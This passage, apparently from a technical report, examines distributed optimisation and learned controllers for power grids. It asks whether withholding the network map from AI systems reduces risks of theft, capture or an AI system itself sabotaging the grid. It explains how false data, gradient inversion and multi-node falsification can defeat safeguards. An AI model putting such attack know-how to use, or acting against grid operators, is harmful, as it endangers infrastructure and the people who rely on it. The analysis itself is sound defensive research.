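Here θ_i^m is the region's own copy, θ_i^c is the latest compromise value, λ_i is the multiplier on the difference between the two, and α sets the size of the penalty.

Third, a coordinator chooses new compromise values for the copies. For two regions that start from zero prices, the compromise is the average of their copies. Fourth, each region updates its prices by the rule λ ← λ + α(θ^c − θ^m), so a persistent disagreement is penalised more heavily each time. The steps repeat until the copies agree closely enough. If every regional problem is convex, as in DC OPF, ADMM provably converges to the same optimum as a central calculation.

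The coordinator needs only the boundary values, and ADMM can run without a coordinator. In the version Alkhraijah and colleagues use, each region calculates the compromise itself from its neighbours' latest values.

The same two-region example shows ADMM at work. The boundary variable here is the transfer from A to B, and α is 0.2.

| Round | A's preferred export (MW) | B's preferred import (MW) | Compromise (MW) | Price paid to A ($/MWh) |
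|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −33.3 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 13.33 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 18.33 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 20.00 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 20.42 |
| 5 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 20.42 |

In the first round A earns nothing for exporting, so its own solution is to import. The price then rises until exporting is worthwhile. By round 5 the two copies agree exactly, but the transfer is still 8 megawatts short of the optimum. Careful implementations therefore stop only when the copies agree and the compromise has stopped changing.

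An oversized penalty makes this problem much worse. With α at 100, the two copies are within half a megawatt of each other after one round, but the compromise is a transfer of only 0.15 megawatts. That plan costs almost $4,500, about the same as not trading.

### Power that flows through a third region

Suppose the example has a second path between A and B, through a third region, C, with twice the reactance of the direct line. Two-thirds of any transfer then takes the direct line and one-third goes through C. If A and B agree on a transfer of 100 megawatts, about 33 megawatts flow over C's lines.

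The prices that A and B exchange do not reflect this. If C's lines already carry 80 megawatts in the same direction and can carry 100, the agreed transfer overloads them by 13 megawatts. C's lines can accommodate a transfer of at most 60 megawatts, so the $3,000 plan is infeasible and the true minimum cost is $3,240. A's operator could measure the power leaving on the line to C, but would need C's limits and flows to know that it was too much.

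Distributed OPF solves this problem if C takes part. C then keeps copies of the angles at its boundaries, the angles determine how the power divides, and C's line limits affect the prices. The guarantee covers only the regions that take part, so every region on a parallel path must take part.

A test on real equipment has the same gap. In *Experimental Validation of Distributed Dispatching of Multiple Active Distribution Networks*, Jacobs, Cai and Paolone (2025) coordinated two small Swiss networks without either revealing its grid model. They note that their method ignores flows on the larger grid connecting the two and may congest it. They leave congestion to the larger grid's operator, who can change generation or use local prices. This is reasonable for two small networks, but it makes the method depend on that operator having the wider view.

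### How close the regions come to the central answer

Hasanzadeh and Kargarian (2025), in *A Benchmark Library for Distributed Power System Analysis and Optimization*, built 40 test cases of 5 to 20,758 buses, each already divided into regions. They solved some of them with ADMM, with the regions taking turns so that each one could use its neighbours' newest values. These are the results for AC OPF:

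| Buses | Regions | Lines between regions | Rounds | Gap from central optimum | Distributed time (s) | Central time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 10 | 461 | 0.04% | 214 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 3 | 12 | 444 | 0.01% | 286 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 16 | 418 | 0.1% | 414 | 1.4 |
| 1,354 | 8 | 62 | 427 | 0.02% | 2,402 | 8.5 |
| 2,869 | 12 | 95 | 1,155 | 0.9% | 5,200 | 50 |
| 4,661 | 14 | 284 | 7,352 | 0.3% | 28,400 | 332 |
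| 9,241 | 18 | 197 | 793 | 0.8% | 9,400 | 639 |

The regions came within 1% of the central cost in every case, which is strong evidence that the cheapest plan does not require a single shared map. But they took more than two and a half hours on the largest case, against 11 minutes for the central calculation, and coordinators must reassess the grid every 30 minutes. Hasanzadeh and Kargarian wrote their solver to check the data and do not claim that it is faster. Regions working at the same time on separate computers could save a lot of time, although the number of rounds might then change.

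The same paper also ran the cases on PowerModelsADA, an existing package for distributed OPF, and got far worse results. On the 200-bus case its answer cost 843% more than the optimum, even though its regional copies had converged. On the three largest cases it reached the limit of 10,000 rounds in both the DC and AC versions. The test put the package at a disadvantage by fixing the penalty at the highest value that the new solver was allowed to reach, often 100 million. The oversized penalty in the two-region example has the same effect. The results are therefore weak evidence about which software is better, but they show how much a distributed method depends on tuning.

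The way the network is divided matters just as much. When the 300-bus case was split into three regions, three ways of drawing the boundaries all gave gaps of 0.01% or less, but with four regions the gaps were 6%, 7% and 20%. Fewer lines between regions did not reliably help, and none of the three methods was always best.

These benchmarks also leave out the N-1 rule. Hasanzadeh and Kargarian sorted the possible failures in a 118-bus case by region and counted 186 line outages, 10 of them on lines between regions, and 54 generator outages. They prepared data for a contingency analysis but did not run one. The ordinary solution took between 150 and 255 rounds, depending on the region boundaries. If each outage needed as many, a full check would take at least 36,000 rounds. The most dangerous outage for a region may also be in another region, so no region could safely check only its own outages.

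### Sending prices down and schedules up

Grids are also divided by level. Below the transmission and distribution operators are aggregators, which control customers' batteries, solar panels and flexible demand. *Iterative Single-Loop Coordination of Transmission and Distribution Systems and DER Aggregators* (Sosnowski, Dvorkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for coordinating all three through a market operator, with only prices sent down and only planned power schedules sent up.

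In each round, the distribution operators add up the aggregators' latest schedules to find how much power they need. The transmission operator solves its own OPF with those amounts and sends back a price for each bus and hour. The distribution operators turn these into local prices that include the effects of their own lines. Aggregators then revise their schedules, with a penalty on large changes, and the rounds continue until prices settle. Aggregators never see the transmission map or reveal to the transmission operator what equipment they control.

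The simulated system had 9 transmission buses, with a 33-bus distribution network at each of its three load buses. Its cost stayed within 0.5% of the central optimum throughout. In current practice, transmission prices are fixed before the lower levels respond. Compared with that, the new method cut costs by only 0.3% without batteries, but with batteries rated at 30% of normal demand, it cut costs by nearly 6% and peak generation by 24%.

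The old method did badly because the batteries all charged in the hours when the original prices were low. Those hours became the new peaks, which made the prices wrong by more than 31% on average. Fixed prices are in effect very late messages, and they did more damage as the devices responding to them became more powerful.

Sosnowski and colleagues also simulated a 57-bus transmission system with 12 distribution networks, where prices settled after about as many rounds as in the smaller system. They did not report how far its cost was from the optimum. The simulations assume that everyone knows demand and sunshine for the day ahead on average. The argument for convergence also assumes that distribution operators make no decisions of their own, such as switching lines, so it does not cover some of what real operators do.

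### Who still holds a map

Distributed OPF divides the network map among regions, each with a complete model of its own buses, lines, limits and generator costs. The largest region has 851 buses in the 9,241-bus case, about 9% of the network, and 87 in the 200-bus case, more than 40%. An AI system that runs one region this way would have as good a model of that region as a central operator would. For an area the size of Cleveland, that could be enough to identify the critical lines.

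Someone also has to divide the grid into regions. The benchmark library computes the boundaries from the whole network, usually by running a clustering program many times and keeping the division with the fewest lines between regions. Its solver also scales the penalties using the reactances and ratings of lines throughout the system. In *Threshold Optimization and Dynamic Adaptation of Distributed Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a study of coordination over 5G networks, a coordinator sends each local controller the details of its assigned area before ADMM starts. Utilities can instead use existing company territories as regions, which the library allows, but the algorithm may converge slowly or badly with those boundaries.

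In some methods, controllers use messages to reconstruct a map of the whole grid. In *Distributed Load Frequency Control of Multi-Area Smart Grid*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated frequency control in six areas that share technical parameters and readings only with their neighbours. Each area repeatedly averages its calculations with its neighbours' until it has approximated the control solution for all six. The cost index was 19.52, compared with 19.50 for central control and 39.45 for an earlier distributed method.

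By the end, each area also has an estimate of the current state of every other area. Two of the matrices it computes add up to the matrix of generator and tie-line parameters for the whole system. Yang and colleagues describe their method as protecting each area's private information. The areas do not send their raw data beyond their neighbours, but each one can work out the parameters of all six from the equations. Limiting which controllers communicate does not by itself stop a controller from acquiring the network map.

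### Late, lost and false messages

The algorithms need hundreds of rounds of messages, and real links fail. Alkhraijah and colleagues model unreliable communication in three ways. Small random errors represent rounding or noise that a region adds to protect its data. Occasional large errors represent corrupted bits or an attacker. In the third model, a working link has a fixed chance of failing in each round, and a failed link has a fixed chance of recovering. They also cite earlier work in which false values injected into the shared data made a related algorithm take longer to converge.

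The two-region example helps explain why one false value may cause only a delay. Any error in the transfer shrinks by 60% in each later round, as long as the messages are correct. A value that is wrong in every round causes a lasting error. If B always reports a price $10 too high, the transfer settles at 133 megawatts instead of 100, and the total cost rises to $3,167. The prices converge as smoothly as before, and A's operator cannot tell a false price from a true one because B might really have expensive generators. Meters on the line between them could expose a false report of the flow, but not a false cost.

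As on the two-inverter feeder, a lost link does harm if the rule keeps running on old messages. Suppose A's computer sets the transfer and receives only one price from B, $40. It keeps raising the transfer, from 60 megawatts to 108, 146, 177 and then 202, where the cost is back above $4,500 and the trade has lost all its value. If A's computer had held the transfer at 60 when the messages stopped, the cost would have stayed at $3,240. Holding the transfer is sensible for a short interruption, but not for a long one, because demand changes.

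A plan that has not converged is a separate problem, because the regions' copies still disagree, and A's plan sends a different amount of power than B's plan receives. Implementations limit the number of rounds, as *Threshold Optimization and Dynamic Adaptation of Distributed Optimal Power Flow* does, to detect that the algorithm has failed. The controllers then need fallback settings.

### Falling back from one mode of control to another

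In *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control*, Rafy, Patari and Srivastava (2026) propose that each device switch between modes of control as conditions change. Each controller runs the logic that selects its mode, so it does not wait for an operator's command to switch. They test this on voltage control in a distribution feeder.

| Mode | Information the controller's command depends on | Main trigger |
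|---|---|---|
| Local | Its own readings, limits and memory | Its own readings look abnormal |
| Zonal | The state of all members of a temporary zone, collected by a leader | Neighbours' voltages are also disturbed, and the devices strongly affect each other |
| Central | Readings and limits from every participating device | Neighbours are disturbed, and voltage is outside its limits or reactive capacity is nearly used up |
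| Distributed | Its own readings and short messages from neighbours | Serves as a normal mode, kept while no trigger applies |

The controllers check the triggers in the order of the first three rows. A timer prevents them from switching back and forth, and at each change they blend the old command into the new one over several steps.

The team tested the scheme on a simulated feeder connected to small Raspberry Pi computers, which acted as the controllers. They first disturbed the voltage readings sent to one part of the feeder. Under central control alone, voltages there swung repeatedly. The new scheme formed a zone around the affected devices and kept the swings bounded, and the rest of the feeder operated as before.

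In the next test, communication was degraded across several zones, and the controllers moved from distributed to central control. Message traffic fell sharply and the system stayed stable. Central control seems an odd response to bad links, since it depends most on one distant computer, but the centre was evidently still reachable in the test. The switch to central control is triggered by voltages and reserves, not by whether the link to the centre works, and a controller that receives no command keeps its last valid one. During Chile's 2025 blackout, the main transmission company's control centre lost its power supply, so a rule like this one would have had no working centre to switch to.

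In the third test, an attacker falsified the voltage reading at one node. That node's anomaly detector, a small neural network trained on normal data, reacted strongly, but its neighbour showed little disturbance. The logic therefore classified the problem as isolated and switched only that node to local control, where its voltage behaved better than with no response. The local rule still uses the node's own voltage reading, so the switch limits the spread of a false reading but doesn't correct it. An attacker who falsified readings at several neighbouring nodes at once might produce the pattern that the logic treats as a genuine wider disturbance.

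Like the voltage controllers described earlier, this scheme depends on a study of the whole feeder. Engineers adjust each device's reactive power slightly and record how voltages change, and the controllers use the results to determine which neighbours matter.

### Trials on real equipment

The field evidence comes from distribution networks, where a mistake affects few customers. None of the trials below dispatched generators on a transmission grid.

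In an early experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university, Gupta, Sossan and colleagues (2018) coordinated one battery and one solar plant, as described in *An ADMM-based Coordination and Control Strategy for PV and Storage*. They ran ADMM every five minutes to divide the work between the two, and a faster controller corrected the power every ten seconds. Because ADMM only had to plan ahead, the ten-second corrections did not depend on it converging in time.

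Jacobs and colleagues went further by linking two separate networks, one at EPFL in Lausanne and one at Empa, a research institute in Dübendorf. Each had solar panels and a battery. Half an hour before midnight, the two networks computed a joint plan for how much power they would exchange with the larger grid in each 15-minute period of the next day. During the day they repeatedly solved a smaller ADMM problem to stay on the plan, and the two batteries shared the correction even when only one site's output changed. The networks tracked the plan accurately over 24 hours.

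The remaining errors arose because the algorithm took time to converge, measurements at Empa arrived only once a minute, and Empa's battery did not deliver exactly the power requested. With these delays, trying to correct each error in full at the next step would have caused large oscillations, so the controller spread the correction over the rest of the 15 minutes. The delays are tolerable when the goal is a 15-minute average, but they would be far too long for responding to events in the final minute before the Iberian blackout.

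The trial closest to everyday operation took place on Bruny Island, off Tasmania, from 2016 to 2019. Three universities worked with the network company, TasNetworks, and a start-up, Reposit Power, to coordinate home batteries using a distributed optimisation algorithm. According to *SmartGridToolbox* (2021), which describes the project's simulation software, the batteries relieved network congestion nearly optimally while benefiting their owners financially. The researchers also simulated 10 June 2018 with each battery operated for its owner's benefit, and compared the load on the island's diesel generator with and without coordination. Although the trial used real batteries and customers, this comparison depends on the simulation and a model of the island's network.

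## Learned controllers with partial views

Distributed OPF divides up equations that engineers have written down. A learned system gets its behaviour from examples instead, so its view of the grid can be wide or narrow in training and, separately, in operation. Federated learning and multi-agent reinforcement learning both have a reputation for avoiding a global view, but they restrict information at different stages. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers, such as one for each inverter on a feeder, to act together on one system. They usually have full information in training and only local readings in operation. Federated learning roughly reverses this. Each owner keeps its raw data during training, but nothing limits the data the finished model can use.

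### Federated averaging

*On Electric Vehicle Energy Demand Forecasting and the Effect of Federated Learning* (2026) applies federated training to forecasting demand at vehicle-charging hubs. In each training round, a server sends the current model to the participating sites, each site trains it further on its own records, and the server merges the retrained models into a new one.

The standard way to merge them is federated averaging, which weights each site by its share of the records:

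w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the set of model weights that site k sends back, n_k is the number of records it trained on, and n is the total number of records across the sites.

Suppose two utilities train a model with a single weight. One has 300 records and ends its local training with a weight of 2.0. The other has 100 records and ends with 4.0. The server computes (300 × 2.0 + 100 × 4.0) / 400 = 2.5, and both utilities start the next round from 2.5. In a larger model, the server averages each weight in the same way. Each utility now has a model that depends on both sets of records, though neither has seen the other's records.

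Like ADMM, the method alternates local computation with a compromise between sites, but the sites compromise on model weights instead of voltage angles at a boundary. It also has a similar weakness. When the sites' data differ a lot, each local model moves towards its own site's best answer between rounds, and the average of those models may suit none of the sites. Researchers call this client drift.

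### Federated learning on grid data

*FedAvgIm* (Hoang, Hollweg and colleagues, 2026) applies federated averaging to predicting whether inverters that share a grid will start to oscillate against it. To predict this, engineers need to know how each inverter's current responds to small voltage disturbances at each frequency. Manufacturers keep their control designs secret, so engineers have to inject disturbances and measure the response. Measuring one inverter across many operating conditions can take hours.

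One study simulated nine inverters, each with between 40 and 390 measured records, and trained the same small neural network of 824 weights in three ways. Training on the pooled records gave the lowest error for all nine inverters, and federated training came close. Training on each site's own records was worst everywhere, with the largest gap at the site with only 40 records. The 250 rounds of federated training needed less than 15 megabytes of communication in total.

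Federated training's advantage over local training shrank when the inverters differed more. In one test, two of the nine inverters had a different filter circuit, and the settings varied much more than before. Federated training still did better on average, but its error for one of those two inverters was far higher than for the others.

Hoang and colleagues also used the model's predictions to judge whether one inverter would be stable at five operating points, on a stronger grid and a weaker one. They tested two sets of predictions, with errors of about 10% and 13%, and judged 17 of the 20 cases correctly. The paper reports 27 out of 30, but that includes ten cases that used the measured response instead of a prediction. Two of the three mistakes were dangerous because they classed an unstable case as stable. The inverter was stable in every case on the stronger grid and unstable in every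 case on the weaker one, so someone who knew only which grid it was connected to would have got all 20 right. The calculation also needs the impedance of the surrounding grid, which the sites do not learn from their shared model.

*Initialization Is Critical* (2026) found a similar gap between pooled and federated training in forecasting electricity demand. It trained models for ten households, five of which took part in each round, and plain federated averaging was less accurate than training on the pooled data. Starting from a pretrained model instead of random weights reduced client drift in most rounds, and a training method built on better starting weights closed much of the gap.

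*Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) compared one federated model for 120 California buildings with separate models for four clusters of similar buildings. On buildings left out of training, the single model was 88.60% accurate and the cluster models averaged 88.98%, so grouping similar buildings helped only slightly. The single model's result is more relevant to partial views because it shows that what the model learned also applied to buildings that had contributed no data.

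### Recovering data from shared updates

Raw records stay at each site, but the updates are calculated from them and can reveal them. Take a model with one input, which predicts ŷ = wx + b, and train it on a single record (x, y) by reducing the squared error (ŷ − y)². The gradients, which tell the site how to adjust w and b, are

∂L/∂w = 2(ŷ − y) · x

∂L/∂b = 2(ŷ − y)

Dividing the gradient for w by the gradient for b gives x, the private input. Suppose w is 1, b is 0.5, and a household's record shows that it used 3 units of electricity in one hour and 4 in the next. The model predicts 3.5. The gradient for w is −3 and the gradient for b is −1, so the server gets 3. It already knows w and b, so it can also calculate the model's prediction and use the error to find that the household used 4 units in the next hour.

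The trick stops working if the site averages several records before sharing anything. If a second household used 1 unit and then 0.5, the averaged gradients become −0.5 and 0.5. Their ratio is −1, which matches neither household and is not a possible amount of consumption.

An attacker can still search for the records that best explain a mixed update. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models that forecast electricity use. The attacker is the server, which follows the training rules but examines everything it receives. It knows the model's design and training settings and has some similar data of its own. It starts with a made-up series of readings, calculates the gradients they would produce, and adjusts the readings until those gradients match the real ones. It also favours readings with a plausible daily cycle.

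For London smart meters, the models used one day of half-hourly readings to predict the next day's. When each update came from a single record, the attack rebuilt the readings almost perfectly from two simple kinds of network, with errors below 0.0001 on a scale from 0 (a perfect copy) to 2. A more complex network, which randomly switches off some of its units during training, was harder to attack, with an error of about 0.19 for the first day's readings. Without the hints about daily cycles, the attack's error on this network rose from 0.21 with one record per update to 0.78 with four.

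Ordinary federated averaging is harder to attack than the single-step updates in these tests, because each site updates its model several times before sending anything. In Hoang and colleagues' study, the smallest site made eight updates per round, each using all 40 of its records. This makes exact recovery of the records less likely but doesn't rule out a leak, and they state that their method offers no formal protection against such attacks. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which considers the same risk for sites that train controllers together, notes that some attacks also use generative models to make the reconstructed data more realistic.

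### Hiding the updates

One defence is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of the sites' updates without learning any single one. Its protection is weaker if several observers each learn a different sum. For example, one controller might receive the sum of the updates from sites A, B and C, which is 11, and another the sum from B and C, which is 9. If the two controllers share these sums, they can subtract one from the other to find that A's update was 2.

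*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not need such a pair. It targets federations without a central server, where each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours. Participants who followed the protocol but shared what they saw with each other could recover honest neighbours' individual updates and reconstruct training data from them, even though the protocol also hid each neighbour's weight in the average. The attack relies on sparse connections, which give the colluding participants different partial sums.

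The experiments used image, text and tabular data, none of it from grids. The result is still relevant to the proposal that AI systems in infrastructure exchange messages only with their neighbours. This limits what each system learns directly, but it also creates the sparse connections that the attack exploits.

Another defence is for each site to limit its update to a maximum size and add random noise before sending it. This gives a guarantee called differential privacy, whose strength depends on a number, ε. At ε = 0.99, adding or removing one participant's data can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance.

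Adding noise for privacy makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends partly on how the sites are grouped. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) studies sites that report to regional aggregators, which pass on only a regional total. The total conceals a site's contribution better when the region has more sites, and not at all when the site is alone. Usually every site is given the same amount of noise, enough to protect the most exposed one. Setting the noise by region instead raised accuracy by up to 14.84 percentage points on an image task and 12.16 on a text task, at ε = 0.99 and with the same protection for the most exposed site. It did not improve accuracy when all regions were equally exposed.

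These figures measure the benefit of distributing the noise well, so uniform noise probably did at least that much harm in those cases. This matters for power grids because some reliability coordinators cover many more control areas than others. Grid companies would also need to consider that Rangwala and colleagues' approach gives sites in large regions less protection against their own regional aggregator, because these sites add less noise and the aggregator sees each site's update separately.

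### What the finished model knows

Secure aggregation and noise protect each company's raw records from the other companies, but they do little to limit what those companies can learn about the grid from the trained model. In Hoang and colleagues' study, the server sends the same finished model to all nine sites, and that model approximates the behaviour of all nine inverters. Each site therefore gets a rough model of equipment elsewhere whose control design the manufacturer wanted to keep secret. Better federated training would give each site a more accurate model of that equipment.

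Federated training also does not determine what data a model receives when it runs. In *Federated Spatiotemporal Graph Learning for Passive Eavesdropping Detection on Smart Grids*, Al Agha and Tajeddine (2025) trained a detector across the wireless devices in a simulated smart grid, with each device keeping its own raw data. The detector looks for slight changes in radio signals caused by an eavesdropper standing near a link. When it runs, it uses the device's own signals and summaries of its neighbours' signal quality and delays. On a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms and has a maximum of 1, it scored 0.949 for single moments and 0.937 for longer sequences. The neighbours' information mainly reduced false alarms. Al Agha and Tajeddine state that by privacy they mean only that the raw data stay on each device.

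A utility could train a model with federated learning and then connect it to a live feed from the whole grid, giving it as wide a view as any control room. Anyone who wants to prevent an AI system from having a map of the network therefore has to restrict its inputs and test what it learned, however it was trained.

### Training together and running apart

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that reward. For voltage control, the reward typically falls when a voltage leaves its limits or when the controllers use more power than necessary. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test environment with three simulated feeders of 33, 141 and 322 buses, which have 6, 22 and 38 controllers respectively. Each controller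 runs one solar inverter, and together they have to keep the whole feeder within its voltage limits.

If each controller learned alone, its reward would change whenever the others changed their behaviour, and it could not identify which of its own actions had helped. The usual solution is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a program called a critic takes the state s of the whole feeder and every controller's action as inputs and estimates their joint value, Q(s, a₁, …, a_n). Each controller has a rule, a_i = π_i(o_i), that depends only on its own readings o_i. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to measure whether each controller's action helped, given what the others did, and adjusts that controller's rule accordingly. After training, engineers discard the critic and install the rules.

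The two-inverter feeder described earlier shows what this training can and cannot achieve. The critic's input distinguishes a sunny day from an evening, but the near inverter measures the same voltage in both, so its rule has to give the same action. Suppose 70% of training hours are sunny and the rest are evenings.

| Near inverter's rule | Far voltage, sunny | Far voltage, evening | Hours outside the limits | Average distance outside |
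|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.06 | 0.94 | 100% | 0.010 |
| Always absorb 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 30% | 0.006 |
| Always inject 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 70% | 0.014 |
| Follow the far inverter's message | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0% | 0 |

Training that penalises the average distance outside the limits will teach the near inverter always to absorb. This cuts the share of hours with a violation from 100% to 30%, but the remaining violations are twice as large as they would be if the inverter did nothing. Reporting only the violation rate would hide this increase in size. Training could also teach the near inverter to use the far inverter's message, if it receives one.

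The local rule also depends on conditions staying as they were in training. If customers at the far end add heaters and electric cars, and 70% of the hours become evening hours, the inverter will keep absorbing. The far voltage will then be outside its limits 70% of the time, by 0.014 on average, which is worse than with no control at the near bus. The rule that uses messages would still work.

The near inverter never receives a map of the feeder, but its tendency to absorb reflects the usual flow of power there, from the far end towards the substation. The training simulator does need the map, so the engineers or companies that train the controllers still hold it and have to protect it.

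### Batteries that learn from their own meters

Liu, Giraldo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning Using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation*, removed the wide-area view from training as well as operation. They simulated three batteries on an 18-bus low-voltage feeder and trained a separate controller for each, using data from its own smart meter.

To learn, a controller has to predict how charging or discharging will change its voltage. Without a map, it treats the rest of the grid as a single voltage source E behind a single impedance Z and estimates both from two successive readings:

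Z = (V₁ − V₂) / (I₂ − I₁)

E = V₁ + Z · I₁

If the voltage is 1.00 when the household draws a current of 0.5, and 0.98 when it draws 0.7, then Z is 0.1 and E is 1.05. Drawing 1.0 should therefore lower the voltage to 0.95.

The meters report only every 15 minutes, and the current may hardly change between two readings. The formula then divides by almost zero, and much of the voltage change may come from the neighbours' demand. Errors reached 2,500% in the simulation. Correction formulas fitted to past data reduced them to about 4% in either direction, and a neural network reduced them to about 2%. Even 2% is substantial, because the voltage is allowed to vary by only 5% in either direction.

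Training this way took about a third as long as training on a full model of the feeder, and the final rewards differed by about 30%. Liu and colleagues consider this difference small enough for the controllers to learn a useful policy. The reward combines battery use with a penalty for voltage violations, so the 30% difference does not measure how often the voltage would leave its limits.

The more serious problem appears when the controllers operate together. Each one was trained in a simulation where no other controller was acting, so each learned to correct the voltage alone. Suppose the voltage is 1.09, and each of three batteries has learned to charge enough to bring it down to 1.04 by itself. If all three charge at once and their effects add up, the voltage falls by 0.15 to 0.94, which is below the lower limit.

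Liu and colleagues' solution is for controllers to exchange messages during operation. When a controller predicts that its voltage will leave the limits, it sends its neighbours the predicted voltage and its planned action. Each battery first scales down its plan, then makes the smallest further change that should keep all their voltages within limits. It calculates that change using a formula, fitted to past operation, for how the batteries affect each other's voltages. The formula partly replaces a network map, which the batteries were not given.

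A controller can follow some network changes on its own because its estimates of E and Z adjust as new readings arrive. But the fitted corrections and the formula for combined effects describe the feeder as it was when the data were collected, so a utility that moved customers to another feeder would need to fit them again. Controllers that learn from a central simulator also go out of date, but engineers can put a new map into the simulator and retrain them before the change takes place.

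The methods withhold different things:

| Method | What training withholds | What the running system lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Other sites' raw records | Nothing, unless its designer limits its inputs |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution | Nothing | Other controllers' readings |
| Local training with neighbour messages, as in Liu and colleagues | The network map and other meters' readings | The map, and readings from beyond its neighbours |

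### RAND's simulation of AI-equipped operators

Overreaction can also come from giving operators too many options. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, simulates an electricity market in which some operators have AI. Generator operators choose how much power to produce and pay the cost. Load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, choose how much to use and benefit from it. All of them incur a heavy penalty if total production doesn't match total consumption. Social welfare is the combined benefits minus the costs and the penalty.

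At each turn, the program randomly cuts some operators off from communications and picks one operator to reconsider its choice. If that operator is still connected, it selects an action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u is its payoff, given what the others chose last, and T sets how strongly it prefers the best option. In the main experiment, operators with AI consider every possible action. Those without it consider only actions close to their current one, because Tapia and colleagues assume that people can evaluate fewer options and avoid large changes.

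Under this formula, the operator occasionally picks a very bad action. If T is 1 and three actions have payoffs of 0, −1 and −5, the operator picks the last one about 0.5% of the time. Over 1,000 turns, the chance of picking it at least once is more than 99%. An operator restricted to the first two actions cannot pick it.

The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI-equipped operators of each type. With one or three of each, welfare rose steadily and ended at around −15,000, where zero is close to the best possible. With six or more, it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell towards a much worse equilibrium, at about −4.5 million. One bad choice by an operator with many options could cause a large imbalance, and the next operator to act often lacked the means to correct it. Operators without AI helped stabilise the system because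 they made only small mistakes, which others could easily correct.

When Tapia and colleagues limited operators with AI to actions near their current one, the runs became stable and settled at about −970,000. The magnitude of that figure is roughly a fifth of that at the bad equilibrium, but about 65 times that in the runs with few AI-equipped operators. They suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better. They recommend limiting the range of actions open to AI systems, keeping human oversight, or using the systems where a bad decision would do little harm.

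RAND published the paper without formally reviewing or editing it, and Tapia and colleagues call the work exploratory. They could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they adapted. In their version, every operator could consider every action, and most runs that left the best state ended in the worse one. The simulation has no transmission lines that can overload or trip, so it cannot show whether the bad equilibrium would cause a blackout. It also represents AI as a program that sometimes chooses badly at random. Runs in which operators were more likely to pick the best option were stable, but the team varied one ability at a time, so it is still unclear whether a more accurate AI could safely use the full range of actions.

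The paper describes operators with and without AI as differing in both information and options, but the simulation varies only their options. Every operator calculates its payoffs from the others' previous choices, whether or not it uses AI. The experiment therefore gives some support for limiting how far an AI system can move a generator or a load in one step, but no evidence that hiding the network map from the system would have the same stabilising effect.

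## Does withholding the map reduce the harm a system could do?

RAND's simulation limited what AI-equipped operators could do, whereas hiding the network map limits what a system can work out. The main reason for hiding the map is fear of informed sabotage, which covers three hazards: someone could steal the map, someone could take control of the system, or the system itself could take harmful action.

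Theft means that someone copies the map from the AI system, or from the company that runs it, and uses it elsewhere. This can happen even when the system is working perfectly. Capture means that an attacker takes control of the system and uses its permissions. Harmful action by the system means that the system itself, with no outsider needed, pursues a goal that conflicts with keeping the grid running.

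Withholding the map does most to prevent theft, since nobody can steal a file from a system that doesn't have it. The control room, the planning engineers and the builders of any training simulator still have copies, but the one removed may be the most exposed. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory on electricity transmission and distribution, reports that well-resourced utilities may build their own AI tools, while smaller ones often buy a product or use an outside service. In that case the map would leave the utility. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, launched a private generative AI model to avoid the security risks of public ones, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives, for which it is an outside service.

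Withholding the map helps against capture and harmful action only if the map would have made the damage worse. The closest evidence comes from security researchers' simulations of attackers with different amounts of knowledge about a grid. In some of these, the attacker is an optimisation program that searches for the most damaging action within its powers, a rough stand-in for an AI system with harmful goals.

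### How a network map exposes a false reading

Many of these studies concern false meter readings. Control rooms catch false readings by checking them against the network map, which a controller without the map can't do.

After the state estimator has found the state x̂ that best fits all the measurements, each meter has a residual, the gap between its reading and the value the fitted state implies:

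r_i = z_i − h_i(x̂)

A large residual suggests a bad meter, but some meters pull the fit towards themselves more than others do, which hides part of their own error. The software therefore divides each residual by its expected size:

r_i / (σ_i √S_ii)

Here σ_i is the meter's expected error, and S_ii, calculated from the map, is the share of an error in meter i that remains in its own residual. For a healthy meter, the result follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The largest normalised residual test raises an alarm if the largest of these values exceeds a threshold. A healthy meter would exceed a threshold of 3 about three times in 1,000.

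Suppose three identical lines join buses A, B and C in a triangle. A generator at A supplies 300 megawatts to customers at C, and nobody generates or uses power at B. The direct line from A to C carries 200 megawatts, and the path through B, which is twice as long, carries 100. Each line has a limit of 210 and each meter has an expected error of 10. The meter on the direct line then wrongly reads 260.

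| Meter | Reading (MW) | Fitted value (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A to B | 100 | 105 | −5 | 0.6 |
| Line B to C | 100 | 105 | −5 | 0.6 |
| Line A to C | 260 | 210 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Generation at A | 300 | 315 | −15 | 2.4 |
| Demand at C | 300 | 315 | −15 | 2.4 |

Only the false reading exceeds the threshold. The software discards it and repeats the fit, and the other four meters' readings are all consistent with a flow of 200 megawatts on the direct line.

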